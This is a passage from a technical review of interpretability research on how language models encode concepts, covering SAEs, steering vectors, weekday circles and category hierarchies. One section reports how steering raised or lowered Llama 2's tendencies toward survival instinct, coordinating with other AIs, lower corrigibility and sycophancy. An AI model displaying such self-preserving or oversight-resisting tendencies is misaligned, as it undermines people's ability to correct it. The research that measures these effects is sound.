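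Absorption lets an SAE activate one fewer latent when one feature implies another. Everything blue is coloured, so an SAE can add the direction for "coloured" to its "blue" latent and leave its "coloured" latent off for blue things. The "coloured" latent would then miss blue things even if the model represents them as coloured, so gaps in a grid of latents are poor evidence that the model's own features fail to combine.

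The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. The objection to Katz's differing analyses of *chase* also applies here.

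### When differences between texts identify the concepts

Because runs can disagree, we need to know when a method is guaranteed to recover the right features. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove such a guarantee for an autoencoder that learns from differences between paired texts. The texts in a pair may differ in several unknown concepts. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes the colour, texture and opinion but not the shape or object.

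The autoencoder uses signed latents and rebuilds each difference vector from as few changes as possible. The guarantee says that the latents will match the true concepts, except for their order, scale and sign, under four assumptions:

- Hidden states are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that change have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the hidden state has dimensions.
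- The changes in the data cover every dimension of the space of concepts that vary.
- The changes are sufficiently diverse. For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

The first three assumptions guarantee only that each latent is some mixture of the concepts. The fourth, the preference for few changes, makes it possible to separate the concepts.

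The requirement of continuous variation excludes strictly two-valued concepts, the kind that componential analysis proposes. An appendix notes that changes with only a finite number of possible values don't satisfy it, and a feature that is always +1 or −1 can change only by +2 or −2. Take the grid for sex and age, and compare the true features with two mixed ones, half the sum and half the difference of the changes:

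| Pair | Change in sex | Change in age | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *woman* to *man* | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *girl* to *woman* | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| *girl* to *man* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *woman* to *boy* | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Describing a difference with the true features, sex and age, takes one non-zero value when one of them changes and two when both do. With mixed features, one an axis from *girl* to *man* and the other from *woman* to *boy*, it takes two values when only sex or age changes and one when both do. If both change in 60 per cent of pairs and only one changes in the rest, the true features use 1.6 non-zero values on average and the mixed features use 1.4. Both sets reconstruct every difference perfectly, so the autoencoder would learn the mixed features because they use fewer non-zero values.

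Graded changes remove this ambiguity. If sex and age changed by varying amounts, half the sum and half the difference of the changes would almost never be exactly zero, so describing nearly every pair with the mixed features would take two nonzero values. Graded changes are not always necessary, though. In the two-valued example, the true features describe the pairs with fewer nonzero values overall if fewer than half of the pairs change both sex and age.

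In practice, the method also worked when the concepts had two labels. Difference vectors for real words probably still vary enough in length to help. Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and measured the correlation between latents and known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.90 for gender and 0.89 when two concepts could change at once, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for an existing SAE. The method's advantage was largest for correlated concepts, at 0.90 against 0.58. On data about refusals and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), it scored 0.62 and 0.71, well below the 0.90 and 1.00 of classifiers trained with labels.

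The first assumption requires the concepts' contributions to add up, so these scores don't test whether concepts combine independently. The autoencoder could also represent an interaction as one more concept. Given pairs of statements that vary in truth and negation, it might recover three latents, for truth, negation and match, and you couldn't tell from its output that one is the product of the other two.

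## Experiments that push a representation towards each pole

A direction can separate two groups of texts perfectly even if the model never uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's hidden states, and observing how the output changes. If a dimension has two opposite poles, adding its vector should strengthen one meaning and subtracting it should strengthen the opposite. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed words both ways along antonym scales but averaged the results of the two. Studies that report adding and subtracting separately often find that one works much better than the other.

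### What a dose-response curve can distinguish

A dose-response curve plots the model's output against the strength of the push, from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive. Suppose that we have a difference vector from sad texts to happy texts and apply it to a neutral prompt:

| What the model has | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| one opposed dimension | happier text | sadder text |
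| a one-sided feature for happiness only | happier text | neutral text |
| a one-sided feature for sadness only | neutral text | sadder text |
| two one-sided features in different directions | happier text | sadder text |
| no feature for either | no change, or damaged text | no change, or damaged text |

The first and fourth rows are identical because a difference vector contains both one-sided features. To distinguish them, one could instead subtract the vector from neutral texts to happy texts. This should produce sadness only if happiness and sadness form an opposed dimension.

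A forced choice between a happy and a sad answer can't distinguish stronger sadness from weaker happiness, the same problem as with *kind* and *cruel* in Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment. A better test would count happy, sad and neutral outputs separately and check whether the text still makes sense.

That last check matters because strong pushes can damage the text while appearing to succeed. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the model's preference between the two answers, but the generated text often became incoherent or went off topic.

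Random vectors and reversed vectors are useful controls. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots sycophancy under positive and negative steering and compares the curves with those for ten random vectors. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), some small positive pushes improved Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vectors. This suggests that the gains depended on the sign of the push, because a benefit from any weak disturbance should have appeared with either sign.

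### Effects of each sign in Llama 2

The standard steering method comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Each contrast pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, followed by a different answer letter each time. They average the differences between the hidden states at the two letters, then add the resulting vector, times a multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt.

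The experiment tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour, and how that probability changed with multipliers of −1 and +1.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Change when subtracting | Change when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
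| corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | −0.12 | +0.26 |
| hallucination | 0.54 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| survival instinct | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| sycophancy | 0.63 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| refusal | 0.78 | −0.22 | +0.08 |

For five of the seven behaviours, adding the vector had at least twice the effect of subtracting it. Refusal showed the reverse, and both adding and subtracting the vector made sycophancy slightly less likely. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but this explains only part of the asymmetry. In log odds, which have no such limits, adding the vector still raised survival instinct by 1.15, and subtracting the vector lowered it by only 0.33.

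The model's starting probability explains more of the asymmetry. Panickssery and colleagues repeated the test with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that encouraged each behaviour. This raised the unsteered probability of preferring immediate rewards to 0.81. Subtracting the vector then lowered the probability by 0.33, while adding it raised the probability by 0.13, reversing the asymmetry. An asymmetry measured from one starting point is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one-sided.

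Survival instinct looks somewhat one-sided. Its unsteered probability was 0.35 with no system prompt, 0.52 with an encouraging one and 0.26 with a discouraging one, but after subtraction it was 0.28 or 0.29 in all three cases. Subtraction seems to have removed what the encouraging prompt added and then had nothing left to remove. Refusal showed no such floor, with values after subtraction of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.41 in the same order. Fifty questions per behaviour are too few to conclude much more.

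In free-form answers to a user who proposed eating only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The second answer is sensible advice, so this example doesn't test whether subtracting the vector produces the contrary of sycophancy, which would be a tendency to disagree with users even when they are right.

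### Inputs that move the wrong way

Averages over many questions can hide large differences between them. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to 40 data sets and two models, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the log odds of the matching answer at each multiplier and fitted a straight line for each input. In several data sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, so the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them.

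The format of the questions was part of the problem. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, others when it was B, and many worked better when it was *Yes* than when it was *No*. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors, so this bias lies in how the model responds to steering. The bias explained much of the variation in some data sets, but in most a good deal remained unexplained.

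A fitted slope doesn't show whether steering works in both directions. If the log odds stay constant for negative multipliers and rise by 2 per unit for positive ones, the best line through Tan and colleagues' seven multipliers has a slope of 1, the same as if the log odds rose by 1 per unit throughout. This matters in practice because the fits in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reject a response that is linear and proportional to the push.

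*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the models' hidden states. Across 36 similar data sets, mostly with a multiplier of +1, steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent by data set. Steering worked better when the hidden-state differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. This fits the requirement that a feature lie along a single line.

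Steering also worked better when the two groups were well separated along the line between their means. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the hidden states formed two tight clusters, as two-valued features would. But every text in the data ended in one of two opposite answers, so there were no intermediate cases that could have fallen between the clusters.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and success across 50 behaviours, but it measured separation as the size of the difference between the groups, whereas Braun and colleagues measured it relative to the spread within them. A large difference is of little use if the hidden states within each group vary even more. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer account of the work by Braun and colleagues, Braun concludes that steering fails when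 a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

### Contrary behaviour or mere suppression

Psychologists already describe personality with scales such as introversion to extraversion, so it seems a natural place to find opposed dimensions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) gave a model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that described it best. With one way of computing the steering vector, the choices moved steadily from one extreme to the other as the steering strength changed. The format guarantees part of this, because choosing fewer extraverted statements means choosing more introverted ones. The effect disappeared when the prompt described a character for the model to play.

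Researchers sometimes train a vector to work in both directions. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) trains a vector so that adding it makes English answers more likely and subtracting it makes answers in another language more likely. Such a vector can work equally well in both directions even though languages such as English and French aren't contraries. That result would show only that training can find one vector with both effects.

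Steering can also suppress a behaviour without producing its opposite. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the model's dominant behaviour was asking the user for help. Stronger pushes along the vectors for persistence and for calibrating risk made it less likely to ask, but no other action took the place of asking at any strength. If the test had forced the model to choose between asking and acting, this could have looked like a move towards independence.

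It is also possible to strengthen both poles at once. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, pool the hidden states from both poles of a concept and find the directions in which they have the most energy, meaning the largest average squared position. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps these directions and shrinks the rest. It multiplies the position along a direction with energy σ by

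σ / (σ + α⁻²),

where α controls how much it keeps. Unlike a difference vector, a conceptor has no sign and doesn't favour either pole.

In one test, a model was told that it was a Republican and given political multiple-choice questions. The conceptor for political leaning increased left-wing choices from 50.3 to 54.0 per cent and right-wing choices from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent, and it eliminated neutral choices. Similarly, the sentiment conceptor made an answer about family warmer and an answer about betrayal more painful.

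So a model may represent whether a text is political separately from which side it takes. Korchinski and colleagues' model of word statistics had a similar feature, an eigenvector that separated neutral words from words at both poles. An opposed dimension could exist alongside such a feature, but a neutral text's position on it wouldn't fully describe that text. The political test is weak evidence by itself, because under 6 per cent of the original choices were neutral.

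### Vectors with reversed effects

All these experiments assume that pushing a hidden state towards texts with a property gives the output more of that property. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many exceptions in attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They computed a difference vector for each head and kept the vectors that did well at separating texts with a concept from texts without it. They then tried more than 40 positive and negative steering strengths and discarded any strengths that damaged the answers.

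Adding some vectors suppressed the concept, and subtracting them promoted it. One such wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, but the model favoured those answers less and less as the steering strength increased. Torop and colleagues found such inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts.

The effect of these inverted vectors is consistent on average across inputs, unlike that of the unreliable vectors Tan and colleagues described. When Torop and colleagues pushed along an inverted vector, later heads also shifted as though the concept were absent. They could use this shift to tell inverted vectors from regular ones with 81 per cent accuracy. Using it to choose the sign for each head improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. They treat the shift as a symptom and don't claim that it explains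 the inversion.

The end of a direction where male texts lie is therefore not always the end that makes the output male, so the labels [+male] and [−male] need checking against both the texts and the outputs. Torop and colleagues' curves show that a single vector can promote a concept with one sign and suppress it with the other. They don't show how often this happens, because the study selected the vectors whose effects were strongest and most consistent in direction. Suppressing a concept such as wealth-seeking may produce only indifference to wealth rather than aversion to it.

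### Why successful steering does not identify a model's features

If steering with a vector changes the output in a specific and coherent way, the model's later layers must respond to something in the vector, but the vector doesn't have to be one of the model's own features. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same examples using seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the rest.

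This could happen if each vector contains part of the direction the model uses. Suppose that direction is v, and that two steering vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with it. If the rest of each vector has no effect and the two remainders are perpendicular, both vectors steer equally well, but the cosine between them is only 0.25. A steering test alone would not show that neither vector is v.

Steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the values at both poles. If the means of the two groups are at −1 and +1 on the line between them, the difference vector has a length of 2. A multiplier of +1 therefore moves a state from the midpoint to +2, twice as far out as the average text at that pole. If the texts cluster tightly around each mean, there may be no ordinary text that far out. A multiplier of 0.5 would move the state to the pole's mean on this line, but the rest of the hidden state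 could still be unlike that of any real text.

Steering a model towards one behaviour can also change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports results for pairs of behaviours where steering towards either one significantly affected the other. In 18 to 26 per cent of these pairs, the two effects had opposite signs, so steering towards the first behaviour increased the second, but steering towards the second decreased the first. The cosine between the two steering vectors cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

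### Whether models treat contrastive directions as special

The size of push needed to affect later layers can help test whether a direction is one of the model's own features. A slight change to an early hidden state has almost no effect on later layers, but the effect grows quickly once the change passes a certain size. If later layers depend on particular features, that size should be smaller for pushes along those features than for pushes in other directions.

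A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B compared difference vectors with random directions and SAE directions. The difference vectors ran from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, each based on thirty matched pairs of prompts. The researchers rotated an early hidden state towards each direction without changing the state's length, then measured how far the hidden state in the second-to-last layer moved. Difference vectors took effect at much smaller angles than random directions did, while most SAE directions behaved like random ones.

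The comparison's design favoured the difference vectors, however, because the hidden states came from one group, such as English texts, and the vector pointed towards the other. An SAE latent may represent only a small part of the difference between English and Mandarin, so we would expect it to have less effect.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used a different measure and also found that SAE directions are privileged. They start from the theory that a network with more features than dimensions must suppress interference between the features while still responding to the features themselves. If so, the model should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

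For each pair of directions, they find the angles α₁ and α₂ at which pushes along each one alone reach a fixed level of effect. They then test mixtures, where φ sets the proportions (0° for only the first direction, 90° for only the second), and fit the angle α at which each mixture reaches the same level:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

A mixture of two directions is as effective as either one alone if p is 2, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, and needs a larger push if p is above 2. When the two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push that either needs alone. The last column of this table shows the result for Gemma 2 9B.

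| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference vectors | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| the most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| directions optimised to have a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

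The two experiments don't really conflict. The preliminary one compared how large a push each direction needed, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided out that sensitivity and compared each direction only with its own mixtures. An SAE direction could need as large a push as a random one and still be more effective than a mixture of itself with another latent. They also tested only the 33 latents that were most active in a sample of texts, so typical latents may behave differently.

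A p above 2 for sex and age would also be evidence that a model uses those two axes rather than the mixtures of them that an autoencoder might learn. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's directions include gender, age, wealth, tense and sentiment, and those for gender and wealth had a p of 2.40. Pushing Gemma towards both "female" and "poor" also produced a story about a homeless woman, as expected if the two features can combine.

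The difference vectors had a p above 2 in all six models tested. The effect is small, possibly because the difference vectors are poor estimates of the true features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. But a high p isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They acknowledge that models might resist small pushes for reasons unrelated to error correction.

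A privileged direction doesn't have to run between two opposites. Of the 33 difference vectors, 19 point from English to another natural language or to a programming language, and neither French nor Haskell is the opposite of English. The formula also can't be used to compare the two poles of a direction, because φ runs only from 0° to 90°, so every mixture uses the same end of each direction.

Researchers could apply the same method to neutral texts, pushing both ways along one direction. If the direction is an opposed dimension, a push towards either pole should take effect sooner than a random push, whereas if it is a one-sided feature, only one of the two pushes should.

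## Concepts with more than two values

Pushing a hidden state towards each of two poles makes sense only for a concept that has them. *Monday*, *March* and *dog* have no opposites. Componential analysis can still describe such words by marking each one plus or minus on several features. Researchers can test whether language models do something similar by measuring the distances between their hidden states, and they have studied the days of the week most closely.

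### The seven weekdays under three hypotheses

Three binary features have eight combinations, enough for seven days with one left over. One possible code is:

- Monday − − −
- Tuesday − − +
- Wednesday − + +
- Thursday − + −
- Friday + + −
- Saturday + + +
- Sunday + − +

If the three directions are perpendicular and equally long, and every day is at distance 1 from the centre, then two days whose codes differ in h signs are 2√(h/3) apart.

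A second possibility is that all the days differ equally. They then form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Seven equidistant points need six dimensions, and at radius 1 each pair is √(7/3) apart. The third possibility is that the days are evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions. At radius 1, days k steps apart are then separated by a distance of 2 sin(πk/7).

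| From Monday to | Three binary features | Simplex | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | 1.63 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Thursday | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| Friday | 1.63 | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 1.63 | 1.53 | 0.87 |

In this binary code, Thursday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Other codes change which days are close, but none can make every pair of consecutive days differ in exactly one sign. Going from Monday through the week and back to Monday returns every sign to its starting value, so each sign must change an even number of times. The total number of changes must therefore be even, but one change at each of the seven steps would make seven.

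No weekday has an opposite on the circle, because seven is odd. On a circle of twelve months, however, January is opposite July, so a difference vector from January to July would look like a dimension opposing winter to summer. April projects onto the midpoint of the line between the two months but lies a full radius away from it, and the directions from April to January and July are perpendicular.

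### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with ordinary SAEs. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle in the plot for one group, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in the plots for two others. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

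The grouping is necessary because an SAE splits a circle among many latents instead of representing its two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs kept improving as the number of latents grew into the dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc. In a list of latents, the circle would therefore look like many one-sided features, although the data has only two dimensions.

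Engels and colleagues also needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The componential grid is reducible in the first way. If *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* are equally common and sit at the corners of a square, the square splits into sex and age. A simplex with a separate axis for each value is reducible in the second way, and Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as a possible example. A circle is not reducible in either way, because the position on one axis restricts the position on the other.

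Real hidden states never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues gave each group two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A line can pass through at most two of seven days spaced evenly on a circle, but if Monday had its own axis, the other six days would all lie at zero on that axis. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other groups with a clear meaning.

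They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the token for the day, they moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as substituting the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle. This is strong evidence that these models use the plane to represent which day the question is about.

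### Why text statistics produce circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* argues that co-occurrence statistics are enough to explain circles, as they were for the parallelograms. Suppose how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then the previous row shifted by one month. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. The first pair, cos(2πx/12) and sin(2πx/12) for month number x, puts the months on a circle, and later pairs oscillate faster.

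Co-occurrence counts for months have roughly this symmetry, and the predicted curves match both word embeddings and the internal representations of a large model. The circle still appears when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, at least with a moderate number of coordinates. This happens because many other words are seasonal, so their associations with each month still reflect the time of year. The male–female analogy remained after a similar deletion for a similar reason.

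This theory also connects two of the three hypotheses. Seven days have three sine–cosine pairs, which span six dimensions. If only the first pair has an eigenvalue above zero, the days form a circle, and if all three pairs have equal eigenvalues, they form a regular simplex. Real statistics should fall in between. If the association between days fades exponentially with the interval, as it does for months, the first pair accounts for between a third and two-thirds of each day's squared distance from the centre. A plot of the best-fitting plane can therefore show a perfect circle while omitting much of what distinguishes the days.

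Historical years don't form a cycle. Their first coordinate runs from the earliest year to the latest, much like an opposed dimension, and their second separates the middle years from those at both ends. So even an ordered scale can curve, with its middle items off the straight line between the poles.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the account to other symmetries. They recover the circle of months and derive a spherical arrangement that others had found for celestial objects. The hypercube model of word attributes also fits, because when an attribute's two values are equally common, swapping them throughout leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. On this view, binary coordinates and circles both come from symmetries in how words co-occur, and the statistics of each family of words determine which one appears.

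### Seven separate states

The circle could represent seven separate days or a continuous scale of time. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days clustered at seven points with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and found that the hidden states moved slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supports a continuous reading, reporting that distances along a fitted curve match distances between the output probabilities that the points on it produce.

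Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the continuous reading on Llama 3.1 8B and found seven separate states. They moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same steps changed the output much more smoothly, which could explain the earlier result. They also measured how strongly the model responds to small changes at points on and around the circle. The response was weakest along seven lines running outward through the days, which are the "spokes" of the title.

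Nothing they tried filled the gaps between the spokes. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the hidden state inward along one day's spoke as the balance between the days became more even, rather than into the gap between days.

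So the weekdays have discrete values, as componential analysis predicts, but there are seven of them. Each spoke also resembles a one-sided feature, since a day can be more or less strongly present and has no opposite on the other side of the centre. The sensitivity results are weaker evidence, because changes in the scores for weekday names account for much of the pattern, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses.

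Their measurements also help distinguish the circle from the simplex. In ordinary web text, neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart in the best plane, close to the 0.87 in the table. That distance alone is weak evidence for a circle, because a regular simplex also projects to a regular heptagon on some planes. However, Gupta and colleagues checked the full hidden states too, and found that the shortest closed route through the averages for the seven days followed the calendar. In a perfect simplex all 360 routes are equally long, so random noise would make the calendar route the shortest only once in 360 times.

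Concepts that vary continuously may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) moved hidden states between the averages for different values of a concept, and the model's colour names and descriptions of temperature changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of layers suggests that smooth steering would be stronger evidence near the start of the model, so the experiment could be repeated there.

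### Calendar sums in base ten

A model can represent months on a circle without using the circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying part of the hidden state at layer 18 from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer *February*. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month. At the last token, where the addition happens, the circle of months becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

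This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which changed the circle at the word for the day or month. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle there. It seems to represent the month named in the question, and the model then adds using features that it also uses for plain numbers. These features repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units instead of every 7 or 12.

### Categories and hierarchies

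Animals, unlike days or months, have no natural circular order. For such categories, Park and colleagues start from one-sided binary features, which a word either has or lacks. The vector for "is an animal" has the same positive dot product with the output vector of every animal word, and a dot product of zero with every other word. If the dot products for *cat* and *dog* differed, pushing a hidden state towards "animal" would also change the odds between those two words.

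A contrast such as mammal⇒bird is the difference between two of these vectors. Park and colleagues prove that, at least for what they call natural categories, the polytope for a category with k values is a simplex with k corners. They also show that directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. Making a text more likely to mention an animal shouldn't favour birds over mammals, so the animal vector has to be perpendicular to the line from mammals to birds.

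They tested the theory on the output vectors of Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet with at least 50 words each. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and measured the rest against it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most noun categories, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the words.

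This is good evidence that the members of a category share a component, but the evidence about the shapes is much weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found simplices as well as perpendicular directions for nonsense categories. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and in 2,048 dimensions four points almost never lie in one plane. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to earlier layers and to multi-token names, such as *Babe Ruth*, which the original method excluded.

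Text statistics can produce a similar hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet. For a balanced tree that splits in two at every level, they prove that the first eigenvector has the same sign for every word and the second separates the two main branches, such as animals (+) and plants (−). Later eigenvectors separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find this order in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors.

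These eigenvectors form a taxonomy in Goodenough's sense, where a variable applies only within one branch. The one for birds and fish, for example, is zero for every plant. They still resemble componential features in running from the most general to the most specific. The two-way splits also reflect the trees tested. Nava and Wyart chose perfect binary trees because WordNet contains many of them. If a branch split into three equally related groups, the same symmetry would arrange the groups in a triangle, with no reason to prefer one pair as poles.

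### Regions in place of global directions

All these accounts look for directions with the same meaning everywhere in the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop that assumption. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that divides the hidden states into regions and describes each region separately:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions of variation within that region, and z gives the position along each direction. The model assigns each hidden state to regions by how probable that state would be in each region. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

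Some regions are narrow, such as one for the token *National*. Its centre promotes words like *Museum* and *Championship*, and separate local directions promote sports leagues and political committees. Others cover a theme, such as film genres. Several neighbouring regions can also make up one concept. For example, happiness and surprise each have their own region within a larger neighbourhood of emotions, rather than positions on a shared scale.

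A feature with more than two values fits naturally into this model, since each value can be a region. Factorisation does not fit naturally, because the directions Wₖ may differ between regions. The componential equation is the special case in which all regions share the same directions. One could test for this by checking whether the male–female direction is the same among kinship terms as among occupations.

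Shafran and colleagues labelled the two ends of each local direction within a region separately, because both ends usually had a recognisable theme. They didn't test whether the two themes were contraries. Rotating the directions within a region together also leaves the fit unchanged, so the method identifies the local space but not the individual axes that could serve as opposed dimensions.

The regions did better than SAEs at isolating information that the model uses. The first three rows of this table come from tests that change what the model treats as an entity's continent, language or country. The last row concerns which option the model selects in a multiple-choice question. The figures are percentages.

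| Information | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, regions | Llama, SAE | Llama, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full model on continent, language and country, but on multiple choice they scored 39, compared with 80 for the full model. So the region containing a hidden state is enough to identify its continent, a category with several values, whereas the multiple-choice information depends on variation within regions. The best supervised method still scored higher in six of the eight comparisons.

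Moving hidden states towards a region's centre also steered the models better than SAE latents did in most settings, with about twice the median score on Gemma. This movement has no natural reverse, so it can't show what lies at an opposite pole. Shafran and colleagues also report that 96 per cent of a typical reconstruction was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because for regions, people judged whether nearby hidden states had a concept in common, while for SAEs, a language model judged whether the description of each active latent matched the text.

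### Recoding a category as binary contrasts

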